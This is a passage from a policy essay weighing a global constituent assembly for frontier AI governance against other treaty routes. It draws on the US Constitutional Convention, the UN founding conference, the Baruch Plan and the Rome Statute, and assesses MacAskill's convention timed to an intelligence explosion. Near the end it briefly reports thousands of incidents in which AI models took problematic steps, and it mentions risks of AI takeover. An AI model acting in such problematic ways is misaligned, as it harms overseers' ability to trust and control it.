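The tyranny of the contemporary itself fits AI less well. In Gardiner's model, people neglect a problem because others will suffer the consequences later. Many people who fear losing control of AI expect it to happen within their own lifetimes, so governments have selfish reasons to act. They hold back mainly because they distrust their rivals. Gardiner rejects that kind of explanation for climate change, but it may be right for AI. His diagnosis is more relevant to choices that later generations could not easily reverse, such as who owns resources in space,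 which is on MacAskill's agenda.

His answer on timing does not apply to frontier AI. He says the convention would be worth holding even if it came too late to help with climate change, because other threats to future generations will follow. An assembly on frontier AI that met after people had lost control of the technology would not be useful against later threats.

### Four other routes

Governments that want international rules for AI could take at least four other routes.

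| Route | Speed | Breadth | Binding force | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with later protocols | From about two years to several decades before strict duties | Potentially universal | Weak at first, stronger with each protocol | No global negotiations for AI |
| Expert-drafted treaty | Draft exists, but negotiation and ratification lie ahead | A coalition led by the US and China, then others | Strong if adopted | No known government sponsor |
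| Council of Europe convention | About two years of talks, then slow ratification | Mostly Europe, with some states elsewhere | Binding, with broad exceptions | 21 signatories by June |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | First reports and meeting within a year | Nearly universal | None | Second session due in May 2027 |

#### A framework convention

A framework convention commits states to a general aim and regular meetings, and leaves strict duties to later protocols. This worked well for the ozone layer. States adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985 with no limits on any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two and a half years later. If consensus fails, a large majority of the protocol's parties can tighten existing limits for every party. States can therefore obtain binding majority decisions without a constituent assembly.

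Climate negotiations went differently. The framework convention dates from 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 leaves each state to set its own target. According to Hourdequin, Gardiner finds the Paris Agreement vague and nearly toothless, with national pledges that fall far short of its stated goal. He fears that such agreements are "shadow solutions", which make people believe someone is dealing with the problem.

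AI resembles the ozone case in that only a few producers matter, but the money at stake makes it look more like climate change. Unlike many ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI also has no harmless substitute. A framework convention would be easier to start than an assembly because states could join before agreeing to any difficult commitments, but for the same reason it might never lead to those commitments.

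#### A treaty drafted by experts

Experts can skip the early bargaining by writing a complete treaty and offering it to governments. Scher and colleagues did this in November 2025 with their draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the parties would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them.

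This is the strictest of the four options and the one aimed most directly at loss of control. It also gives governments a draft treaty to accept or amend, whereas an assembly would begin with months of talks about its own rules. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, already has a binding treaty on AI. Negotiators from its members and several other countries wrote it between 2022 and 2024. It requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

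Ratification has been slow. The European Union ratified the treaty on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania's signature on 15 June brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026, separate notice). The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. In mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no date of entry into force for the EU.

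Countries anywhere in the world may join the treaty once it is in force, and its parties will be able to amend it, so in principle it could expand. The Trustless Computing Association called it praiseworthy but said it fell "massively short" on safety and concentration of power. That criticism seems fair in substance, because a treaty about respecting rights in the use of AI barely addresses whether anyone may build a system that nobody can control. Adding inspections and limits on training would amount to negotiating a new treaty, and China had no part in writing the existing one.

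#### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has moved faster. The General Assembly created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and by September 2026 the panel had published a preliminary report and its brief on the Hugging Face breach. Tanner and colleagues say all 193 member states took part in the Dialogue's first session, but the co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, lists delegations from 163 countries among more than 3,000 participants. That is still several times the number of countries that have signed either the European treaty or China's agreement.

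Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising its evidence. Their caution may help negotiators later, since governments that distrust one another need a description of the danger that none of them wrote. The panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue's current mandate ends with its session on 3 and 4 May 2027.

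### When an assembly would be the better choice

States can take more than one route. Gardiner suggests holding his convention alongside the climate talks, and an assembly for AI could likewise draw on the UN panel's evidence and use the treaty by Scher and colleagues as its first draft. The assembly would still take time and political effort from its members, so it has to offer something that the other routes can't.

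An assembly would offer little if states wanted only a few fixed prohibitions, which negotiators can write straight into a treaty. It makes more sense for founding an organisation that must keep deciding which systems are dangerous, whom to inspect and who gets access to shared computing power. Nobody can foresee those decisions, so states have good reason to care about how the organisation will make them. Governments that fear an agency with too much power would also have a chance to write its limits themselves.

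An assembly also makes sense only if the cooperation of many states matters in practice. As long as the United States and China host nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, an agreement between them could achieve most of what a global charter could, and probably sooner. If twenty or thirty countries could build dangerous systems, a deal between two would leave large gaps, and the others could reasonably demand a part in writing the rules.

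Those countries would also have to want a strong charter already, with only a small minority blocking it. Otherwise a voting rule would not help. The United States and China would have to accept votes they might lose, or the other members would have to be able to found a useful institution without them.

Lastly, an assembly needs enough time. It might draft a charter in weeks, but agreeing on its rules beforehand and ratifying the result afterwards could take years. Even China's undemanding organisation was not ratified quickly. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) dates China's own ratification to 6 November, almost four months after the signing. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), no other founding member had approved the agreement before then. If dangerous systems are likely to arrive sooner than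 an assembly could finish, the leading powers should make a narrow agreement first. An assembly could then widen it and give it permanent institutions.

Of these conditions, AI in late 2026 clearly meets only one, the need for an organisation that keeps making new decisions. The Dialogue's session in May 2027 could change that assessment. The Center on International Cooperation expects the next co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas. If a large majority of governments backed inspections or limits on frontier AI and a handful refused, that would be a good reason to move the talks to a body that votes. If most governments again put capacity-building first, an assembly would probably found a development agency.

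## What past founding conferences show

Much of the case for an assembly comes from history. In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, Guerreschi (2024) called the convention that wrote the US constitution the model to copy, blamed vetoes for the failure of the Baruch Plan, and cited the International Criminal Court as proof that NGOs and small states can found a major institution. MacAskill's example was the United Nations, whose founding conference met in San Francisco in 1945.

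| Case | Who convened it | Decision rule | Time taken | Who stayed out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1787 | Congress, after five states asked for a convention | One vote per state, simple majority | Nearly four months | Rhode Island | A federal government from 1789 |
| San Francisco, 1945 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China | One vote per state, two thirds | Two months | Enemy and neutral states, which had no invitation | The United Nations |
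| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The UN General Assembly, which set up a commission of 12 | Majority in the commission, then the Security Council with its veto | Six months to the commission's vote | The Soviet Union and Poland abstained | No treaty |
| Rome, 1998 | The UN General Assembly | One vote per state, two thirds if consensus failed | Five weeks | The United States, China and Israel, among others | A court that opened in 2002 |

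### Annapolis and Philadelphia

After independence, the thirteen American states formed a loose union under the Articles of Confederation, which Congress adopted in 1777 and which took effect in 1781. The Articles gave Congress no power to levy taxes or regulate trade between the states. In 1786 Virginia invited the other states to discuss trade at Annapolis, Maryland, but only twelve delegates from five states attended, according to Teaching American History's *Annapolis Convention Resolution*. Four more states had appointed delegates who did not attend, and Maryland, the host state, sent nobody. The twelve thought they were too few to settle trade questions, so after four days they called for a larger convention in Philadelphia the following May. They wanted its delegates to have wider powers than their own, an idea they took from New Jersey's instructions to its delegates.

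Guerreschi, in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, hoped his first summit would be an Annapolis for AI. He thought that once five to seven diverse states had gathered, it would be "relatively easy" to attract dozens more. Some American states were harder to persuade. Six chose delegates for Philadelphia before Congress had approved the meeting, as Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention* recounts, but others first wanted formal authority and a limited agenda. Congress provided both on 21 February 1787, and New York, Massachusetts and three more states then agreed to take part. New Hampshire's delegates arrived only in late July, and Rhode Island refused to send any. A handful of states could start the process because all thirteen already recognised a congress that could endorse it, whereas Guerreschi's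 summit had no such body.

The U.S. Constitutional Convention sat from 25 May to 17 September 1787. Seven states made a quorum, according to the Quill Project's *U.S. Constitutional Convention 1787* (2021), and each state cast one vote, whatever its size. Under the rules in Teaching American History's *Tuesday, May 29*, nobody could publish or pass on anything said in the room without permission. The delegates also declined to record how each member voted. According to Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention*, this was because Rufus King of Massachusetts expected opinions to change often, and George Mason of Virginia thought a written record would make people slower to change them.

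These rules probably helped the delegates to compromise, but they are hard to reconcile with Guerreschi's argument. He opposed leaving a treaty to the United States and China partly because outsiders could not follow the talks, and Americans in 1787 could not follow the convention's debates either.

Congress had called the convention "for the sole and express purpose of revising" the Articles, but the delegates replaced them. The Articles allowed changes only with the consent of Congress and all thirteen legislatures, so Rhode Island alone could have blocked any amendment. The new constitution would instead take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it, each through a specially elected convention. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788, and Virginia and New York followed within weeks. North Carolina did not ratify until late 1789. Rhode Island ratified in May 1790,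 after the new Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

The Philadelphia convention of 1787 gives governments a reason to hesitate before sending delegates to an AI assembly. The campaign wants states to agree on a mandate beforehand, but the Philadelphia delegates also had a mandate, to revise the Articles of Confederation, and they wrote a new constitution instead.

The campaign's own account contains several errors. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, by Guerreschi and Savio, dates the Articles to 1781 and puts Annapolis nine years later, when the gap was five. It says the constitutional convention lasted two months, when it lasted almost four. It also says state legislatures ratified the constitution, when state conventions did. This last error matters for a treaty on AI. Madison and others wanted conventions because legislators would have been voting away some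 of their own powers, and because a text approved by delegates whom voters had chosen for that purpose would have a better claim to override state law. A treaty on AI would normally go to national legislatures, so it would lack both advantages.

#### How far the comparison holds

Even when described accurately, the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 is a weak guide to a global assembly. The thirteen states already shared a congress, and George Washington, who had led them to victory four years earlier, presided over the convention. Most of their leaders shared a language and a legal tradition. Countries considering an AI assembly have the UN, but it has far less power over them than even the weak Congress had over the thirteen states.

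The differences in power between the states at Philadelphia were also much smaller than those between countries today. Virginia had nearly thirteen times as many people as Delaware in the 1790 census, while India has more than 100,000 times as many as Tuvalu. The gap in computing power between the United States and most other countries is too wide for a ratio to be useful. Small states at Philadelphia could plausibly insist on equal seats in the Senate, and they got them. Guerreschi accepts that these differences matter, and offers extra voting weight to richer, more populous and more powerful states.

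The delegates represented a small electorate, which Guerreschi puts at one adult in eight. Guerreschi calls the convention an "astounding success" apart from that, but the exclusions helped to make agreement possible. To keep the southern states in the union, the delegates counted three fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, and they barred Congress from ending the slave trade for twenty years. The enslaved people harmed by that bargain had no delegates. The bargain did not last, since the states went to war over slavery in 1861. Governments at a global assembly could also reach agreement by placing the burdens on people whom none of them represents.

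The change in the ratification rule is the part of the Philadelphia example that does support Guerreschi. Most states wanted a stronger union, and the new rule prevented one or two holdouts from blocking it, as they could have under the old rule. But Rhode Island, one of the holdouts, was small and surrounded on land by other states. The rule would have worked much less well against Virginia, the largest state, whose convention ratified by only 89 votes to 79.

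### San Francisco

The great powers had worked out much of the UN Charter before the San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945. American, British, Soviet and Chinese diplomats produced a draft at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in the autumn of 1944. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the main outstanding question, voting in the Security Council, at Yalta in February. They also decided to invite only states that declared war on the Axis by 1 March, although Argentina was later admitted as an exception. Close to fifty delegations attended.

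The draft gave each permanent member of the Security Council the power to block any decision that was not procedural. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) shows that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto in nearly all cases, although people often remember it as Stalin's demand. They disagreed about whether a power should lose its vote in a dispute it was party to. Stalin refused to accept losing it, and at Yalta the others settled for a much narrower rule, under which a party to a dispute abstains only when the Council is considering a peaceful settlement.

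American leaders had their own reasons for wanting a veto. In 1919 the Senate had rejected the League of Nations, partly because senators feared that membership would drag the country into other people's wars. Truman later wrote of the Charter that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate". MacAskill's account, in which the United States wrote the Charter almost entirely, gives too little weight to Moscow, because the drafters had to satisfy both the Soviet government and the US Senate on the most contested clause.

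#### What the smaller states could change

The other delegations proposed hundreds of amendments. Their most persistent spokesman was Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, who treated the Dumbarton Oaks text as a first draft. He accepted a veto over the use of force, because the great powers would have to do the fighting, but he objected to "a veto on a talking match".

On 22 May the smaller states sent the sponsors 23 questions about how the veto would work. The questions exposed a disagreement that the great powers had not noticed or had preferred to leave alone. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, answered that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute, but the Americans had publicly said the opposite. The Soviets gave way only after Truman's envoy in Moscow, Harry Hopkins, raised the matter on 6 June with Stalin, who dismissed it as insignificant.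 James thinks Stalin may have felt able to compromise because he had just got what he wanted in Poland.

Without such an ally, they lost. Evatt proposed an amendment to free the Council's conciliation efforts from the veto. In *Evatt to Chifley*, a cable to his government, he had already predicted that "most countries will yield" under pressure and hope for improvements later. Ten states voted for the amendment and twenty against, with fifteen abstaining and five absent. When Evatt reported the result on 13 June, he called it remarkable evidence that the conference agreed with him, since Belgium, Canada, India and others that had declared support for Australia's general position had abstained. He may have been right about their views, but their private agreement did not help him pass the amendment. The same pattern could easily occur in an AI assembly if small states feared offending Washington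 or Beijing.

The American senator Tom Connally told the delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say that they "tore up the charter". He ripped a copy to pieces in front of them. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. The full conference later adopted the Charter unanimously, with the heads of delegation standing to vote, according to Statehood Hawaii (2020).

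Smaller states did better on matters the great powers cared less about. Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* credits Evatt and his allies with widening the scope of the General Assembly and giving the UN a larger economic and social role. Minutes published by the US State Department show that the American delegation was also willing to lower the vote needed to call a conference to revise the Charter from three quarters to two thirds. This concession has made almost no difference, because any amendment still needs ratification by all five permanent members, as Evatt had complained at the time, and no such conference has ever met. The AI campaign also promises periodic reviews of its charter, and states that dislike the first version should find out who could block a revision before they rely on those reviews.

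The majority at San Francisco could not rewrite the veto clause, so on that question the conference only approved terms already set. It was closer to a constituent assembly on the powers of the General Assembly, where the majority had more room to rewrite the text. Roosevelt had put prominent Republicans in the American delegation to avoid repeating the failure of 1919, and the Senate gave its consent by 89 votes to 2. The Charter took effect on 24 October, just four months after the signing. Nearly every state in the world has since joined, but permanent members have repeatedly used their vetoes to stop the Security Council from acting on wars and mass atrocities.

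### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly of the new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission with twelve members, the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. The commission was to propose ways to keep nuclear energy peaceful and remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. Its talks never led to a founding conference, but they are the closest precedent for attempts to put a dangerous new technology under international control.

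Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as the American representative, presented his plan on 14 June. His speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, called for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that threatened world security, license and inspect the rest, and survey the world's uranium and thorium. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought inspectors would miss violations unless they understood the technology better than anyone they inspected.

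The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working and the treaty had set punishments for violations. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. He said there must be "no veto" to protect states that broke their promises.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and two UN committees under the Security Council would share scientific information and oversee compliance. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Gromyko insisted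 that the great-power veto apply to all atomic matters. Guerreschi and Savio describe both plans as free of the veto, which is wrong about the Soviet one.

#### Did vetoes cause the failure?

Guerreschi says that the Baruch Plan failed to get past the vetoes of the five permanent members, but four of the five voted for it. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that the Commission approved the American proposals on 30 December, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. By then Gromyko had agreed that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, and Kihss considered the veto over punishments the only major disagreement left.

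A narrower version of Guerreschi's claim is true, in that the veto was the formal obstacle to the plan. The plan went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the Council asked for a second report in March 1947. OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history, calls the plan a dead letter by then. Newspaper readers that winter could reasonably have thought the veto was the real obstacle.

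Soviet archives cast doubt on whether Stalin would have accepted the Baruch Plan. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says that he and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

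Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. One was the order of the plan's steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have let the United States learn what it wanted to know and then withdraw without giving up much. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the plan asked them to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

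No ordering of the steps could fully solve the problem of inspection, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure American officials would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Many of these officials had little enthusiasm for a deal anyway, because they expected their atomic monopoly to last for years. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda by the middle of 1946.

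Removing the veto would have made the plan less attractive to Moscow. A Soviet scientific adviser expected any international authority to be "probably… American" in practice, since the United States and its allies dominated the UN. A veto is the main protection available to a state that expects to lose most votes. China might have the same concern about an AI agency with an American-led majority, and the United States would have similar doubts about one in which developing countries outvoted it.

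Without a Security Council veto in 1946, the ten states could have adopted a treaty, but Stalin could still have declined to ratify it. The American promise to give up the bomb depended on controls that worked everywhere, so the United States would have kept its weapons. A constituent assembly would have had the same outcome. The Commission's vote was already about as good a result as an assembly could hope for, and it changed nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise doubt that a better process would have led to agreement. They think agreement would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power.

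They also warn against reading too much into a single case. Some of the differences they list make international agreement on AI easier. The great powers of the 1940s had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than today's do. Other differences make it harder. Private companies lead AI development, AI has far greater economic value than nuclear technology, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous training run.

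The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, with much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. The great powers agreed on an agency once it no longer threatened anyone's arsenal, and before all of them had nuclear weapons. France first tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, although Guerreschi and Savio write that the agency was founded only after all five permanent members had solid nuclear capabilities.

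### Rome

The International Criminal Court is the campaign's best example of what states can do without the leading powers. In 1989 Trinidad and Tobago asked the UN General Assembly to revive an old proposal for such a court, mainly hoping to prosecute drug traffickers. A UN body of legal experts finished a draft in 1994, and committees of government delegates spent the next few years revising it. From 1995 a coalition of NGOs, organised by the World Federalist Movement, briefed delegations and campaigned in their home countries. About sixty governments, including Canada and Germany, formed a "like-minded" group that wanted a strong, independent court. According to JURIST's *The Rome Statute Archives*, negotiators combined the scattered proposals into a single text at a meeting in the Netherlands in January 1998.

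Guerreschi is right that a small state and a network of NGOs began a process that ended in a treaty, but they also had nearly a decade of preparation inside the UN and help from several rich democracies.

The conference opened in Rome on 15 June 1998 with delegations from 160 countries and 124 NGOs. On the last day the chairman, Philippe Kirsch of Canada, presented a complete text and asked delegates to treat it as a whole, because it was "a very delicate balance". The United States proposed an amendment to stop the Court from trying anyone from a country outside the treaty without that country's agreement. Norway moved to take no action on the amendment and won by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. Norway made the same motion against India's proposals to limit the Security Council's role and to list nuclear weapons among the banned weapons. The United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted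 by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998) gives the final vote as 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions.

The United States had asked for an unrecorded vote, so nobody can be sure who all seven opponents were. The United States, China and Israel openly said they had voted no. *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court* (Scharf, 1998) names Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Yemen as the others. Some lists wrongly include Russia, which voted in favour.

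Those who did not support the statute complained about the procedure as well as the text. China said that the conference should have decided by consensus. Israel objected that public pressure and lack of time had pushed aside basic rights of states. Singapore, which abstained, said that a small group had written important provisions in the last hours. Even Trinidad and Tobago, which ratified the statute the following year, abstained because it left out both the death penalty and drug trafficking. A deadline and a vote produced a treaty at Rome, as the AI campaign hopes they would at Geneva, but several governments felt that others had rushed them.

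#### The Court and the states that opposed it

The Court opened in July 2002 and had 125 members at the start of 2025. Because the American amendment failed, the Court can try citizens of any country for crimes committed on a member's territory. A majority of states thus created a court with some legal power over countries that had rejected it, but the Court has no police and depends on governments to make arrests.

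The United States has opposed the Court most forcefully. President Clinton signed the statute in 2000, but in 2002 the Bush administration said it did not intend to ratify it, and Congress authorised the president to use all necessary means to free any American the Court detained. The first Trump administration sanctioned the Court's prosecutor in 2020. The second sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges in 2025, after the Court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. Hungary, a member, received Netanyahu in April 2025 without arresting him and gave notice that its membership would end in June 2026.

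Russia signed the statute but never ratified it, and withdrew its signature in 2016. The Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He has had to plan his travel around the warrant, but when he visited Mongolia, a member of the Court, in September 2024, the government did not arrest him. In 2020 the prosecutor declined to investigate China's treatment of the Uyghurs, because most of the alleged crimes took place inside China, where the Court has no jurisdiction.

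The defendants who reached the courtroom came from weaker countries. Until 2022 everyone the Court had publicly charged was African, which led several African governments to accuse it of bias. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they would leave. Such uneven prosecution is a serious failing in a court meant to apply one law to everyone, but the Court does try and convict people, and it would probably not exist without the vote in Rome. An AI agency founded over American and Chinese objections might end up in a similar position. It could set rules for AI systems used on its members' territory but would have no access to the laboratories that train them.

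### What the successful cases had in common

The voting rule does not explain which of these efforts produced a working institution. The Baruch Plan won every vote cast in the Commission, a better result than the Rome Statute's, but produced no institution. A detailed draft was not essential either. Delegates at San Francisco and Rome started from one, but those at Philadelphia founded a lasting government from a short outline. Fear was not enough either, since the diplomats who considered the Baruch Plan first met within a year of Hiroshima, and few diplomats have had a clearer picture of the danger.

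A better explanation is how much each institution needed from the states that disliked it. The American union could begin with nine members and wait for the rest. The Court can hold trials without help from the United States or China, as long as a government willing to arrest its suspects can reach them. The UN's founders believed it would be useless without the great powers, so they accepted the veto those powers demanded. International control of atomic energy could not work without the Soviet Union, and no concession would have been enough, because Stalin wanted his own bomb.

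Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and they are not a fair sample. People remember Annapolis because Philadelphia followed it, but most meetings that call for a larger meeting are forgotten. Still, the explanation suggests that the parts of the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's plan have very different chances of success. Its laboratory could start with whichever states were willing to pay for it, as the Court started with those willing to join. A worldwide ban on dangerous AI is much closer to the control of atomic energy, because it would need the states with the most to give up to take part from the beginning.

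Those states would at least start from a more even position than in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the superpowers might have found a fair exchange more easily if both had had bombs and been equally strong. China has far less computing power than the United States, but it also trains advanced AI, so each government would have training of its own to stop on the first day.

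## Who convenes the assembly, and when

Congress endorsed the Philadelphia convention, and the UN General Assembly called the conference in Rome. No government or institution has taken on that role for AI, and the two existing plans differ on who should do so and when. Under the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a few diverse states would begin the process, and the assembly would meet once enough others had joined. MacAskill proposes that the United States call a convention when experts declare that an intelligence explosion is starting.

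### Seven states, then fifty

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative wanted to begin with "seven or more globally diverse states". The first seven states and AI labs to join would agree on an initial version of the assembly's rules. In return, the Initiative promised them substantial but temporary economic and political advantages, which in an earlier version included extra votes. Further summits would follow every four months. Once more than 50 states had joined, with at least half of the world's population and GDP between them, the members would set a date and settle the assembly's mandate and election rules. The Initiative hoped to have a working organisation within about three years, by late 2027.

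Seven governments can agree on a text more easily than fifty, and later members would know roughly what they were joining. But the states that wrote the first rules would also receive the largest rewards. Those early advantages would not be worth much if later members could rewrite the rules, but fixing the rules would give populous countries a reason not to join, and the campaign can't reach its threshold without them.

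Whether the campaign could reach that threshold without the United States or China depends on their shares of world population and output. In 2025 the world had about 8.2 billion people, 17% of them in China and 4% in the United States. World output was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, with 26% from the United States and just under 17% from China. The table shows how much of the rest of the world would have to join in each case.

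| Which of the two joins | Share of other countries' population needed | Share of other countries' GDP needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 87% |
| China only | 42% | 58% |
| The United States only | 58% | 42% |
| Both | 36% | 13% |

Without either power, the population requirement is demanding but possible. If India stayed out too, the campaign would need countries with more than four fifths of the remaining people. The GDP requirement is much harder. Countries other than the two powers produce about 57% of world output, so the campaign could miss only seven percentage points. Germany and Japan produce nearly eight, so if both stayed out, the assembly would have no date even if every remaining country joined.

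Adjusting GDP for price differences helps somewhat, because the two powers' combined share falls to about a third and the campaign would need roughly three quarters of the rest. Either way, the United States could probably prevent the assembly by persuading a few close allies not to join.

In spring 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative said that the United States and China could each join at any stage, but that it would suspend whichever joined first until the other joined too. If a suspended member does not count towards the threshold for convening the assembly, one of them joining would not help, and the campaign would need either both of them or nearly every other state. The two countries would then have something close to a joint veto over the date, even though the plan was supposed to let smaller states begin.

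The campaign never came near the threshold. The four states whose UN missions it met in March 2024 had a combined population of 120 million and a combined GDP of $1.4 trillion, each between 1% and 2% of the world total. Even China, with a great power's diplomatic resources, had recruited only 38 founding members for its own AI organisation by November 2026.

The Initiative could drop the GDP condition, or it could ask the UN General Assembly to call the meeting, as Trinidad and Tobago's allies did for the criminal court. Every state has one vote there and none has a veto, so a majority could convene an assembly without meeting the GDP condition. The Initiative planned to seek the General Assembly's approval only later, to bring the finished organisation into the UN system while keeping its full autonomy. Asking earlier would have tested support better. A majority vote would at least set a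 date for the assembly, though it would still not bring in the countries that build frontier AI.

### A convention called when the explosion begins

The benchmarks that guide MacAskill's panel of experts could include AI system tests, AI investment figures and macroeconomic indicators, but the panel would make the decision itself. Its declaration would trigger the month-long pause that the United States had promised in advance, and the convention would meet during that month.

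Other countries could send delegates in an advisory role, but only if they also verifiably paused frontier development and stole no models. Taken literally, this would admit almost every country, since most have no frontier development to pause. MacAskill considers only the United States, China and some European countries essential participants.

He wants the panel to act before AI systems pose a serious risk of taking over, and before one country has become far more powerful than all the others. Until then, the leading country's rivals have some leverage because they can threaten to steal its models, refuse to sell it essential equipment or, in the extreme case, retaliate with nuclear weapons. Once those threats lost their force, delegates to a convention would have little to bargain over.

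*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that some agreements, including agreements to share power, may be possible only before the explosion. In one of its thought experiments, the past century's events happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Institutions often can't speed up to match. After the Pfizer vaccine's trial results came out, the American drug regulator took almost a month to hold a key meeting on it, about as long as MacAskill's whole convention would last. The delay was possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

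The pause is meant to give delegates ordinary days to think, but it would stop only the development of new frontier systems. People could still use existing ones throughout the month, including to design weapons.

MacAskill also doesn't want the convention to meet too early. Politicians rarely act on dangers beyond their time horizons, and he expects many more of them to take an intelligence explosion seriously when the signs are clear. A declared starting point would also turn a gradual process into an event that campaigners could rally around and think tanks could prepare for.

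His other reason for waiting is that AI will be better at helping people deliberate. He thinks this could dramatically speed up delegates' work in deciding what to do. For instance, AI systems could find conflicts between draft treaties or estimate what a clause would cost each country. That seems plausible, and useful for a meeting with only a month to write several treaties. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself predicts that human brains and institutional schedules will limit good decision-making even when people have superintelligent advisers.

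Delegates would also have to trust the advice. Many of the best AI assistants would come from the companies whose work the convention was meant to restrict. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused real harm. A Chinese delegation would have more reason to doubt an American model's advice on a treaty about American models. If each delegation brought its own system, the countries with the best AI would get the best advice.

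### Objections to the timing

MacAskill concedes that his plan works best for a medium-speed takeoff, in which progress accelerates over several months or a few years. A takeoff lasting days or weeks would be well under way before the delegates met, while ordinary politics could cope with one that lasted decades. He defends the plan on the grounds that medium speed is his best guess, a takeoff within weeks is very unlikely, and an unnecessary convention would do no significant harm. To guard against a fast takeoff, governments could agree beforehand that the pause would begin as soon as the panel made its declaration.

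An automatic pause would solve half of the problem, but governments would still have to choose delegates, give them instructions and get them to the meeting. The Rome conference took five weeks even though delegates arrived with a draft that had taken years to prepare. The very fast case also looks less remote than it did when MacAskill published his note. In September 2026, Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and senior scientists at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the signatories to a white paper on the subject. Olson reports that it describes one scenario in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. The paper also calls an intelligence explosion far from certain, because shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

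A country must also be more than a month ahead to pause for a month without losing its lead. MacAskill expects the front-runner to be that far ahead, but he accepts that the plan might fail if it isn't. He is thinking mainly of the United States and its foreign rivals. American companies also compete with one another, and none would want to stop while the others continued, so the government would have to bind all of them. The executive order of June 2026 created no mandatory licences that the government could suspend to do this.

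Countries that are behind could spend the month trying to steal the leader's models. MacAskill thinks they would gain more by joining the convention and helping to write the treaties. This is less convincing when delegates can only advise, because a government that expects the United States to ignore its advice loses little by stealing. It could also do both, unless the United States could detect the theft quickly enough to send its delegates home.

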